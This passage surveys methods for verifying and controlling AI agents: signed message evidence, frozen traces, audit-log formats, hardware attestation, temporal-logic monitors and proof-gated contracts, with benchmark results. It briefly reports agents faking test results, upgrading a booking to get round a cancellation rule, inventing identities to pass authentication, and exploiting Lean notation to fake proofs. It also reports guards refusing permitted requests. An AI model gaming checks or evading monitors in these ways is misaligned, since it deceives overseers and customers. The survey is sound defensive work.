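3. It confirms that the approval answers the request, that the request concerns the decision, and that the approval led to the attached grant.
4. It confirms that $120 is within the limit, that the order number is right and that the grant hasn't expired.

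B needs all three records because A names its own tool calls. The approval alone would show that Alice approved a call with a certain name, but not what the call did. An early draft of the protocol accepted such approvals.

Other claims depend on tool results. A can run a tool itself and report the result, or an *executor* outside A's control can run it and report to the signer. The signer records the source in a field that A can't set. A's own report never counts as proof of a claim, because A could invent a test result, report it to the log and then cite that record, which would be intact and correctly signed but false.

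Each claim gets one of three results:

- **Proven:** the evidence is valid, and a record from someone other than the agent supports the claim.
- **Unproven:** there is no evidence, there is only the agent's own report, or the records don't settle the matter.
- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, its evidence is invalid, or none of the attached records supports it.

One failed claim is enough for B to reject the message. If no check fails but a claim is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat that claim as the sender's word. The following variations of the refund request show the difference:

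| Change to the message | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | approval proven | accept |
| adds "the tests passed" without evidence | test claim unproven | accept-unproven |
| adds the test claim with A's own report | test claim unproven | accept-unproven |
| adds the test claim with the executor's report | test claim proven | accept |
| alters the hash of an approval record | approval failed | reject |
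| asks for $500 | amount exceeds the grant | reject |

As Ghosh points out, the protocol takes its name from proof-carrying code, but its "proof" is a signed record and is only as trustworthy as the signer. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and checkpoints. Witnesses protect only the checkpoints. The executors and the people who approve requests are also part of the trusted base, but the language model, its prompt and its planning code aren't.

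### What the benchmark measured

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web requests, file changes and approvals. The labels came from what had happened in each run, not from a verifier's verdict. Of the 712 messages that were false in some way, the protocol accepted 10 (1.4%), marked 76 as accept-unproven and rejected 626. Two separately written verifiers agreed on every message and took a median of about 1 millisecond.

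All 10 accepted messages cited evidence that was genuine but out of date. In five, the sender cited a test suite's pass, although the suite had failed after the code later changed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that had since changed. The protocol accepted every message in the benchmark's category for outdated evidence. The 1.4% therefore mostly reflects how many of these messages Ghosh included, and an attacker who knew of the weakness could send only messages of this kind.

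Ghosh also modelled what other protocols would accept. The table shows three of them: signed web requests with protection against repeats, receipts showing that a record is in a trusted log, and signed permissions for purchases.

| What is false | Messages | Signed requests | Log receipts | Purchase permissions | Proof-Carrying Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement about an event | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
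| The evidence (forged or borrowed) | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
| The authority | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| The delivery (repeated or misdirected) | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| The spelling or encoding | 96 | 96 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| The message as a whole | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The present state (outdated evidence) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total accepted | 712 | 682 | 550 | 504 | 10 |

Log receipts caught more than half of the forged or borrowed evidence but only 10 of the 192 false statements about events. The receipts confirm that a record is genuine, but no rule connects the record to the sender's claim, so a genuine record can accompany a false claim.

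The comparison favours the new protocol. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the types of false claim and built the benchmark. The benchmark represents the competing protocols with models based on their specifications, and some of those protocols were designed for narrower purposes. They also have no "accept-unproven" verdict, which the new protocol uses as a warning. A receiver using the new protocol that ignored this warning would act on 86 false messages instead of 10. Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve the protocol. In the first full run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of them for reasons other than outdated evidence. Ghosh corrected those faults, added 47 messages and ran the test again.

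The protocol missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set beforehand. It was supposed to accept no false messages, and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had evidence from someone other than the agent. It proved 76 of those 78 claims, or 97.4%. In the other two cases, an agent had reached a website that returned a "not found" error. The executor recorded the call as unsuccessful, so the protocol could not prove the true claim that the agent had reached the site.

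A receiver can reduce the risk from outdated evidence by setting a maximum age for records, or by checking a file's hash against the file it holds. Ghosh's planned remedy is a hash chain. The signer would add the hash of the latest record in A's run to each message, and A would have to supply every record from the claimed event up to that point. Leaving out a later test failure would break the chain. Each later record would add about 1 kilobyte, compared with 4 to 6 kilobytes for a typical message with one claim today. The chain wouldn't reveal a failure in a different run.

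### Freezing a trace before anyone sees the answers

It also matters when the trace is frozen. Suppose the shop tests an agent on last year's refund requests and already knows which were fraudulent. If someone can edit the agent's decisions after comparing them with the answers, the test result can't be trusted, even if a hash would reveal any later change to the edited trace.

*ActiveEvidence* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that answers questions with the help of images. A controller decides which images are worth opening, and labels record whether a case needed images and which ones were helpful. The researchers first commit to a hash of the complete trace, then an independent program checks the trace, and only then do they join it with the labels.

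They prove that this order keeps the labels out of the trace, on the condition that the controller's choices depend only on the data it may see, its budget and declared random numbers. Then

P(trace | visible data, labels) = P(trace | visible data),

so the labels give no further information about which choices the controller made. The commitment prevents later changes to those choices. It doesn't prove that the controller never saw the labels earlier, which is a condition of the theorem. The team therefore logged access to the labels, and found none before the freeze in 128 normal cases. They also looked for indirect leaks through caches, error messages and response times.

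Some of the evidence about the controller must come from outside it, so a separate monitor handles every image request, records the response and its cost, and keeps the commitment where the controller can't access it. Hu and colleagues note that hashes from the controller alone show only that its decisions were consistent with its own model, not that the record is complete or matches what the monitor observed.

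In tests, the checks detected 97.3% of injected violations, such as reading labels early, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean traces. They also detected 96.7% of 2,000 cases in which the team altered a trace after the run. As with other statistical tests, a team could still publish only the best of many runs.

### Two proposed formats for agent records

Different companies' records need a common format to be comparable. Two proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. A draft is valid for at most six months and isn't a standard. Both proposals build on SCITT, an IETF architecture for placing signed statements in append-only logs.

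*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has one party sign the records of an agent's actions and another store them. The company that operates the agent signs a record for each important action, such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data. An independent custodian with no stake in the agent's behaviour stores the records in a hash chain. It checks each new record's sequence number and its link to the previous record, then returns a signed receipt. An auditor can later verify a record's contents, signature, sequence number and place in the chain without the operator's help.

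This arrangement protects against an operator that alters its account later, but not one that records a false account at the start. Proof-Carrying Messages, by contrast, protect against a lying agent but assume an honest signer. Emirdag states that a record doesn't show that an action was correct, legal or commercially sensible, and that the guarantees no longer hold if the operator also runs the log or conspires with the custodian. The draft also excludes attacks on the model itself, such as hidden instructions.

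Emirdag argues that a missing number would reveal a suppressed record even if an attacker controlled the recording software. This is true only if the record already had a number, because software that drops an action before numbering it can number the remaining records without a gap. The draft also requires records to reach the custodian within 300 seconds of capture, but the custodian can confirm only when a record arrived and must rely on the operator's software for the time of capture.

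*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording a whole conversation, including messages, tool calls, results, system events and, where available, the model's reasoning. One signature can cover the complete record, and the record's holder can then place it in a SCITT log. The format names the recording tool separately from the agent, but its signature format doesn't require the signer to be independent of either.

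Birkholz and colleagues' first stated goal is to assure that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone can't do this, because entries can change or disappear before someone signs the record. They write that signing reveals tampering but satisfies only some of the requirements for trustworthy evidence. For information about how the recording was made, they turn to remote attestation, in which a device or system provides signed evidence of its own state.

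### What hardware attestation adds

With hardware attestation, the processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. An outside auditor can compare this hash with that of the approved recording software. If the operator loads a modified recorder, the hashes will not match. The auditor still has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, but not the operator's word about which software started.

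TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies this idea to agents. The security company OPAQUE developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation. The foundation announced on 25 August that it would govern the specification (Linux Foundation, 2026). The project page *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes a signed record that connects the hardware environment, the policy in force, the type of data and the tools the agent called. This version is a developer preview, and version 1.0 may not be compatible with it.

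In Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls remained in force during a run. It cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. A trustworthy record of the policy in force would help people investigate such an incident, but it wouldn't show that the policy was adequate.

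MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* warns that most attestation methods check a system only when it starts, although an attacker can compromise it later. A valid start-up measurement therefore doesn't guarantee that the same software was still controlling the agent when it acted.

| Proposal | Formal status | Who signs | Who keeps the log | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
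| Emirdag | individual Internet-Draft, intended as informational; expires on 15 October 2026 | the agent's operator; the custodian signs receipts | an independent custodian | that the action was correct or legal, or that the operator recorded it truthfully |
| Birkholz and colleagues | individual Internet-Draft, intended as a standard; the February version expired on 29 August 2026 | no particular party | a SCITT log, if the holder uses one | that the recorder captured everything correctly before signing |
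| *TRACE v0.1* | developer preview under Linux Foundation governance | a key rooted in the hardware | a SCITT-style log | that the software stayed intact, if the hardware checks it only at start-up |
| Ghosh | version 0.1 of an independent protocol | a signer outside the agent's control | the signer | that the recorded state is still current, or that the signer is honest |

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that wide adoption of TRACE would make it possible to prove what agents did. For example, the record could show that approved software sent a €150 refund request to the payment tool and received the reply "success". An auditor would also need evidence from the bank to establish that the customer got the money.

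## Checking a run against formal rules

A frozen trace can show what an agent did, but not whether the agent was allowed to do it. Many rules depend on the order of events. Suppose an agent tidying up a file server may delete a file only after a successful backup, with no write to the file between the backup and the deletion. The agent is permitted to make all three kinds of call, so a checker that examines one call at a time can't find a violation.

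### A rule as a small machine

A checker for this rule has to remember only whether each file has a current backup. For one file, it can be a machine with three states:

| State | After a successful backup | After a write | After a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not backed up (start) | backed up | not backed up | violated |
| Backed up | backed up | not backed up | backed up |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

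Failed backups and all other events don't change the state. On the trace backup(a), write(a), delete(a), the machine moves to "backed up", returns to "not backed up" and ends in "violated". Without the rule's last clause, the write wouldn't change the state, so the machine would still be in "backed up" at the deletion. The trace would then pass even though the agent had destroyed the only copy of the latest version.

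*Linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf) is a notation for rules of this kind. It adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- G p: p holds at every event from now on.
- F p: p holds now or at some later event.
- X p: p holds at the next event.
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that.

Let b, w and d stand for a successful backup, a write and a deletion of the file. The formula

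N = (¬d U b) ∨ G ¬d

forbids a deletion before the next successful backup, and its second half covers runs in which no further backup happens. The whole rule is

N ∧ G(w → N),

so N must hold at the start and again from every write. In the example, N holds at the start because the backup comes first. It fails from the write onwards, because the deletion follows without a new backup. The rule without its last clause is N alone.

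Every LTLf formula can be turned into a finite automaton, a machine like the one above, that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use this standard result in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. After each event, their supervisor, ContrAgent, updates the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied, so the work per event doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

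### What an unfinished run can settle

The state "violated" has no exit, so after a single forbidden deletion the run remains in violation whatever the agent does next. A rule is a *safety property* if every violation can be detected at some point in the run and no later event can repair it. If a trace contains no violation, the agent has followed the rule so far, but its next call may still break it.

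No unfinished trace can settle the rule "every request is eventually answered", or G(request → F answer), because an unanswered request may still get an answer, and after that answer another request may arrive and go unanswered. Xiao and colleagues therefore distinguish permanent verdicts from current ones, which become final when the run ends.

| Rule | Trace so far | Verdict during the run | Verdict if the run ends here |
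|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion rule | backup, delete | satisfied for now | satisfied |
| Deletion rule | backup, write, delete | violated for good | violated |
| Every request is answered | request | violated for now | violated |
| Every request is answered | request, answer | satisfied for now | satisfied |

Adding a deadline turns the requirement that an agent answer a request into a safety property. If the agent's next action after a request must be an answer, any other action permanently violates the requirement.

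### Checking afterwards and blocking during the run

A check after the run can use the complete trace, and anyone with the trace and the rule can repeat it. But it can't restore a deleted file. To prevent the deletion, a monitor has to examine each proposed call before the tool executes it. Xiao and colleagues build on Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), in which an execution monitor halts a run at the first action that violates the policy. This enforces safety properties, but it can't enforce a rule that every request must be answered, because halting the run leaves any pending request unanswered.

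ContrAgent uses the same checker for both jobs. During a run, it adds each proposed call to the trace. If the call would permanently violate a rule, it rejects the call and returns the reason to the model. Before the session ends, it sends the agent a list of any outstanding duties. Each rule can have an assumption about the environment, such as that the authorisation service returns valid limits. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent attributes the problem to the environment instead of the agent in its report.

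Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
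| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the judge made the agent refuse many permitted requests. With a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

### Agent-C

A monitor that only refuses calls leaves the agent to find another way. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which steers the model while it is writing the call. Agent-C's rules use five predicates. Before and After require one call to precede or follow another, Seq requires two calls to occur in a given order, Forall puts a restriction on every call to a given tool, and Exists requires at least one call.

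The *Before* predicate can express the rule that every deletion needs an earlier successful backup of the same file. But each predicate relates at most two calls, so it can't rule out a write between the backup and the deletion. To do that, a developer would have to add a *state check*, a read-only function that reports, for example, whether the latest backup matches the file. Kamath and colleagues use such a check for refunds, which must go to the original payment method or a gift card.

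Agent-C translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into one logical formula and uses the solver z3 to check whether it is satisfiable. A satisfiable formula means that some continuation of the run would obey every rule. Agent-C allows the call only if z3 reports "satisfiable". The z3 bugs that Philipp found produce wrong "unsatisfiable" results, so in Agent-C they would block a permitted call but not let a forbidden one through.

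If the call fails the check and the model's weights are available, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another from that point. With a closed model, it has to send the whole prompt again. On airline tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, rewriting from that point used 54% fewer output tokens than resending the prompt. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error for the model to read at its next step.

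The tests used τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each, a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a written policy. "Completed" in the table means the agent did the task and obeyed the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
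| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in the retail tasks in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took 44% longer than the unrestricted agent.

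Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies themselves and judged conformance by analysing the finished traces. The 100% conformance score shows that the agents obeyed this encoding, which the method is designed to guarantee, but it can't show whether the team misread a clause. The theorem about whole runs covers only those that end with every duty fulfilled, and Agent-C can also end a run in an error state with duties outstanding. The completion figures are more informative because they come from the benchmark's own test of whether the task was done.

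### Soteria

Agent-C makes sure that a permitted continuation exists, but that continuation might not complete the customer's task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan, which is verified before any tool runs. The plan is a flow chart whose steps call tools and whose branches depend on the results.

In the Soteria example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the booking was made within the last 24 hours. It omits a check required by the policy, that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, the language of the machine-checked robustness certifier, and adds a log that numbers every call. It expresses the policy as a condition on this log, that by the end of every path through the plan, each cancellation comes after a passing check for the same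 reservation. The faulty plan can log a cancellation without this check, so Dafny rejects the plan. The model then gets the error message and up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

Dafny also checks that every call meets the tool's stated requirements and that the plan can't get stuck. The proof depends on accurate descriptions of the tools, and the plan can't contain loops. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

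The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor tests every proposed call against the rules and blocks violations. It works directly on the recorded values, without a solver. It also checks the tool's result against the tool's description and aborts the run if the two don't match. At the end of the run, it looks for unfulfilled duties, such as reading a file back after writing it. The agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and can use them to recover from a blocked call. Other designs require the agent to supply a proof with each action.

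He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which covers long office and file-handling jobs. Soteria had no rule violations with any of the four models, while no other method exceeded 93% conformance. The table gives the share of tasks completed for two of the models. The column for the best alternative counts only runs without a violation.

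| Model | Tasks | No monitor, violations allowed | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | airline | 48.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

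These figures come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning attempts. Soteria then averaged 50.8%, and AgentSpec, an older rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so Soteria's advantage is uncertain in that setting. Soteria also costs more on conversational tasks because it makes a new plan at each turn. For Claude Opus 4.6 on airline tasks, the cost rose from $0.32 to $0.80 per task.

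Plan verification alone didn't keep the agents within the rules. On the airline tasks, conformance without a monitor was 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor raised both to 100%. It also raised the share of tasks completed without a violation, from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### From a written policy to formal rules

All three systems start from formal rules, but companies write their policies in ordinary language. A mistake in translation affects every later check, and the checker will still report success. Suppose the policy is "back up files before deleting them" and a language model drafts N, the rule without its last clause. The draft is a valid formula and a reasonable reading of the sentence, but it allows a file's latest version to be lost.

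The teams use language models to draft the formal rules and people to validate them. In ContrAgent, the model turns each sentence of the policy into a formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program fills these with tests from a fixed list, such as "this tool was called". The system then translates the formula back into plain language for a person to review. The reviewer can miss an omission, because N translates back to something like "no deletion before a backup", which sounds like the original policy. A reviewer would be more likely to notice the gap if asked whether the sequence backup, write, delete should pass.

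He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause and confirmed that each enforceable rule about changes to data had at least one formula covering it. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 airline, 33 retail and 41 Toolathlon rules. They still found missing and wrongly encoded rules while auditing their results, and corrected them. Soteria's perfect conformance is therefore measured against rules that the team changed after seeing some results.

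Few studies have measured how often models mistranslate text into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that models usually write valid formulas, but that these often don't mean what the text means. Its figures for correct meaning come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate task descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. GPT-4o produced valid files 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a planning file differs from a temporal rule, so we can't infer from these numbers how often a current model would mistranslate a company policy.

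Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft Agent-C's retail rules. The drafts contained some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B had the same conformance and completion rates with them as with the handwritten rules. Equal scores on 115 tasks don't show that the two sets of rules agree on other runs.

To measure the effect of missing rules, Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs known to be unsafe. ContrAgent flagged about 75% of them. Correcting trace-reading errors in the most influential test raised the share by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules.

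### Obeying the rule and defeating its purpose

An agent can also satisfy a correctly translated rule in a way its writers didn't intend. In one of He and colleagues' test runs without a monitor, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation. The airline's policy lets customers cancel business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded the reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

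Soteria would have blocked this run for two reasons. The agent skipped the flown check, and it didn't look up the reservation again after the upgrade. The formal cancellation rule relies on the cabin class from an earlier lookup, and every lookup in this run came before the upgrade. Neither reason concerns the workaround itself, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and then ran the flown check would satisfy both rules.

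Blocking unsafe actions may encourage agents to look for ways around the rules. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past the authentication check. This is a single study, however, and Agent-C and Soteria mostly raised completion rates, probably because they help the agent find a permitted alternative.

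One reply is that people can correct an explicit rule once they know about a loophole. The airline could forbid cancellation after an upgrade in the same run. But the agent or the customer could wait for a new session, so the rule would need to check the reservation's history. The rule would also stop a customer who had upgraded for an honest reason from cancelling.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover only what is visible in tool calls and that harmful content needs a separate check. A second language model could judge whether a run respects the policy's purpose, but its verdicts can vary and it may refuse too often, as the judge did on SOPBench.

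Formal rules can also be too strict. All three τ²-bench policies forbid an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. With the rule included, the model completed no task without a violation in all four attempts. Without the rule, it did so for 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains.

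## Requiring a proof before each action

The monitors in ContrAgent, Agent-C and Soteria themselves determine whether a proposed call obeys the rules. They need an answer for every call, so their rules have to be simple enough for a program to decide at runtime. A gate that only checks proofs can enforce more complex rules. The agent sends a proof with each call, and the gate checks it step by step, which can be quick even if the proof was hard to find. Proof-carrying code divides the work the same way, but its producer proves one statement about a whole program, while an agent has to prove a new statement for each call.

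Requiring a proof also changes what people have to write down in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a self-driving car. It is easy to state that the car must not crash, but hard to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to a crash. A rule about permitted actions needs that list. With a proof gate, people state the condition that must hold and describe what each action can do, and the agent must prove that its chosen action preserves the condition.

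If a family wants to spend at most €2,000 on three hotel nights, a rule that caps each night at €600 keeps them within budget, but it also rejects one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which would cost only €1,900. A program could easily track the running total instead. But someone has to work out the right rule for each condition and show that it is safe, and some conditions are so general that no program can decide them in every case.

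### A travel contract

In the main example of *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. Both sides sign a formal contract, and a program called the Airlock enforces it. The Airlock holds the traveller's passport and the agency's €300 fee, and the agency's agent can act only through the tools that the Airlock offers. Three conditions must hold at every moment:

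- The bookings commit the family to at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also sets a goal of a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. When the agent proves it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the €300 to the family.

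Each tool comes with a model D(i, s, s′), which covers every state s′ that can occur while the tool runs with input i from state s. These include intermediate states and states that result from failures or other people's changes. For a booking capped at q euros, the committed total either stays the same or rises by q. The Airlock counts the full cap before it contacts the payment provider, because a charge can arrive before any confirmation does.

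From the contract and the model, the Airlock derives the statement that the agent must prove, called the *obligation*. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract's conditions, and let v be the part of the state that the agent can see. The obligation is that, for every state s of the running contract that matches v and satisfies C(s),

D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

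The first line rules out a model that covers no outcomes for some call. With such a model, "every outcome is safe" would be true of that call however much damage it did.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 for the first night and wants to book a hotel with a good enough rating for the second. If it caps the booking at €1,100, the total afterwards is €900 or €2,000. Both are within the budget, so the obligation is true, and Lean's built-in automation can prove this kind of arithmetic. If it caps the booking at €1,200, the total could reach €2,100, which is over the budget. The obligation is then false, so a sound checker will accept no proof of it, even if the hotel would have charged less.

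The €1,100 booking is safe but unwise, since it leaves no money for the third night. The conditions protect the family's budget but don't stop the agent from ruining its own chance of being paid.

A proof also has to hold for every possible value of whatever the agent can't see. If the contract hid the committed total from the agent, the agent would have to allow for the full €2,000 being already committed, so it could never prove that a paid booking was safe.

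When a call arrives, the Airlock does the following:

1. It confirms that the contract permits the tool and the input.
2. It forms the obligation from the signed contract.
3. It has Lean's kernel check the agent's proof against that obligation.
4. If the proof is correct and still in time, it runs exactly this call, once. Otherwise it returns the reason for the rejection, and the agent can try again.

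The Airlock writes the obligation itself because an agent could submit a statement that looks right but means something else. For example, a macro could replace the obligation with "True", which is trivial to prove. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a case in which agents exploited notation changes in a Lean submission system this way.

In the paper's sample session, the agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating. The Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an address falsely presented as the visa office's. The Airlock rejects this call too, because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock didn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the trick to block the two calls.

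### Changes while the agent looks for a proof

Prices and bookings can change while an agent is working on a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine in repeated cycles and publishes an updated view after each one. The agent chooses how many cycles its proof should stay valid for, and the proof must cover every state those cycles could lead to. Choosing more cycles gives the agent more time but also more states to cover. If the cycles run out first, the request expires.

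The control routine also protects the contract when the agent does nothing. Suppose a company lets an agent run cloud jobs on a budget of €100. The jobs cost at most €10 an hour and can take half an hour to shut down. The contract must keep enough money for the shutdown, so its condition is

bill + 10 × 0.5 ≤ 100.

If the control routine runs once an hour, it can safely wait for another hour only if

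bill + 10 × (1 + 0.5) ≤ 100,

which means a bill of at most €85. Above that, it stops the jobs. The agent can't spend the reserve, because any call that did so would break the condition.

### Two theorems and seven assumptions

The commitment theorem states that the contract's conditions hold at every instant from its start until it closes, including in the middle of a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The theorem's proof is by induction on the contract's steps. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the conditions. Every later step is either a run of the control routine, which the contract's designers must prove safe beforehand, or a call with its own accepted proof. Each step therefore leaves the conditions satisfied for the next.

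The completion theorem states that a contract ends in at most one of three ways:

- It never starts, because the agreed starting conditions didn't hold.
- The Airlock settles it, in which case the goal held when the payment began.
- The Airlock terminates it for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa.

If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. So the family can't block a payment once the agent has proved the goal, and the agency can't collect one without that proof. But neither theorem guarantees that the agent will finish the job or that the bank will complete the transfer.

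These results depend on seven assumptions. The examples of failure below apply them to the travel contract.

| Assumption | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | the checker accepts no proof of a false obligation | a bug in the checker lets a bad proof through |
| Complete tool models | each model covers every state that can occur during a call | a booking tool books twice after a timeout, but its model allows for one booking |
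| Safe start and control | the control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant | the routine waits too long and misses the deadline |
| Faithful execution | the Airlock runs the call that it checked | someone changes the amount after the check |
| Faithful records | the recorded state describes the real world | a provider charges €950 against a limit of €900 |
| Adequate contract | the conditions and the goal cover what the parties wanted | the agent books a hotel and a flight for different dates, which the contract doesn't forbid |
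| Isolation | the agent can affect the system only through the Airlock | the agent also has the payment password |

The first four assumptions are enough to show that the recorded state obeys the contract. If the records are faithful and the contract is adequate, the result also holds in the real world. Isolation makes the result independent of the agent, so a different or hostile agent doesn't require a new proof about the tools.

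Adding the agent's direct payments to the tool models would not remove the need for isolation. If the agent could overspend at any moment, every model would include an outcome that exceeds the budget, and the agent could never prove a call safe. Isolation doesn't keep information from an outside company that runs the agent's language model. That company receives whatever the agent sees, even though every tool call has a proof.

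The project's public repository contains the definitions and proofs in Lean 4 and identifies which of the paper's results they cover. The paper reports no test with an agent, and its sample session is an illustration with simplified proofs, so there is no evidence yet of how often a real agent would complete such a contract.

### Four other designs

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, also uses Lean but gives the language model less to do. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a small program makes the final decision. Lean checks a precondition and a postcondition for each action, and the certificates for each step combine into one for the whole run. The conditions are decidable, so Lean can check them by calculation without the model having to find a proof.

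Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof step, so a certificate could pass an ordinary check without proving anything. Koomullil therefore also audits what each proof depends on. A certificate is valid only if it depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and the assumptions that the system declares.

In a test in a sandboxed file system, this method blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden text patterns. This was short of the 95% target, though the method blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The remaining third of the unsafe actions passed with valid proofs because the formal conditions didn't cover them. According to Koomullil, the log of these actions showed which conditions needed extending.

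In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check the agent's requests with a solver instead of trusting proofs from the agent. They object that writing proofs takes the model extra computation and that a proof might not match the action that runs. Their agent submits a structured request, such as a transfer with an amount and a recipient. A fixed program translates the request into a formula, and the solver z3 tests whether the formula is consistent with the current state and the safety rules. If it is, the action runs.

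This gate makes the decision itself, so it can handle only rules that z3 can decide. The Airlock derives the proof obligation from the call it is about to run, which answers the serious objection about mismatched proofs.

The two gates also establish different things. A consistency test shows only that some outcome obeys the rules. Suppose an agent may spend €102 and proposes a €100 transfer with a fee of up to €5. If the formula did not fix the fee, z3 could choose a fee of €1 and find no contradiction, even though any fee above €2 would break the limit. Wu and colleagues avoid this by giving every action exactly one outcome in their model. The Airlock instead requires a proof that covers every fee the tool's model allows.

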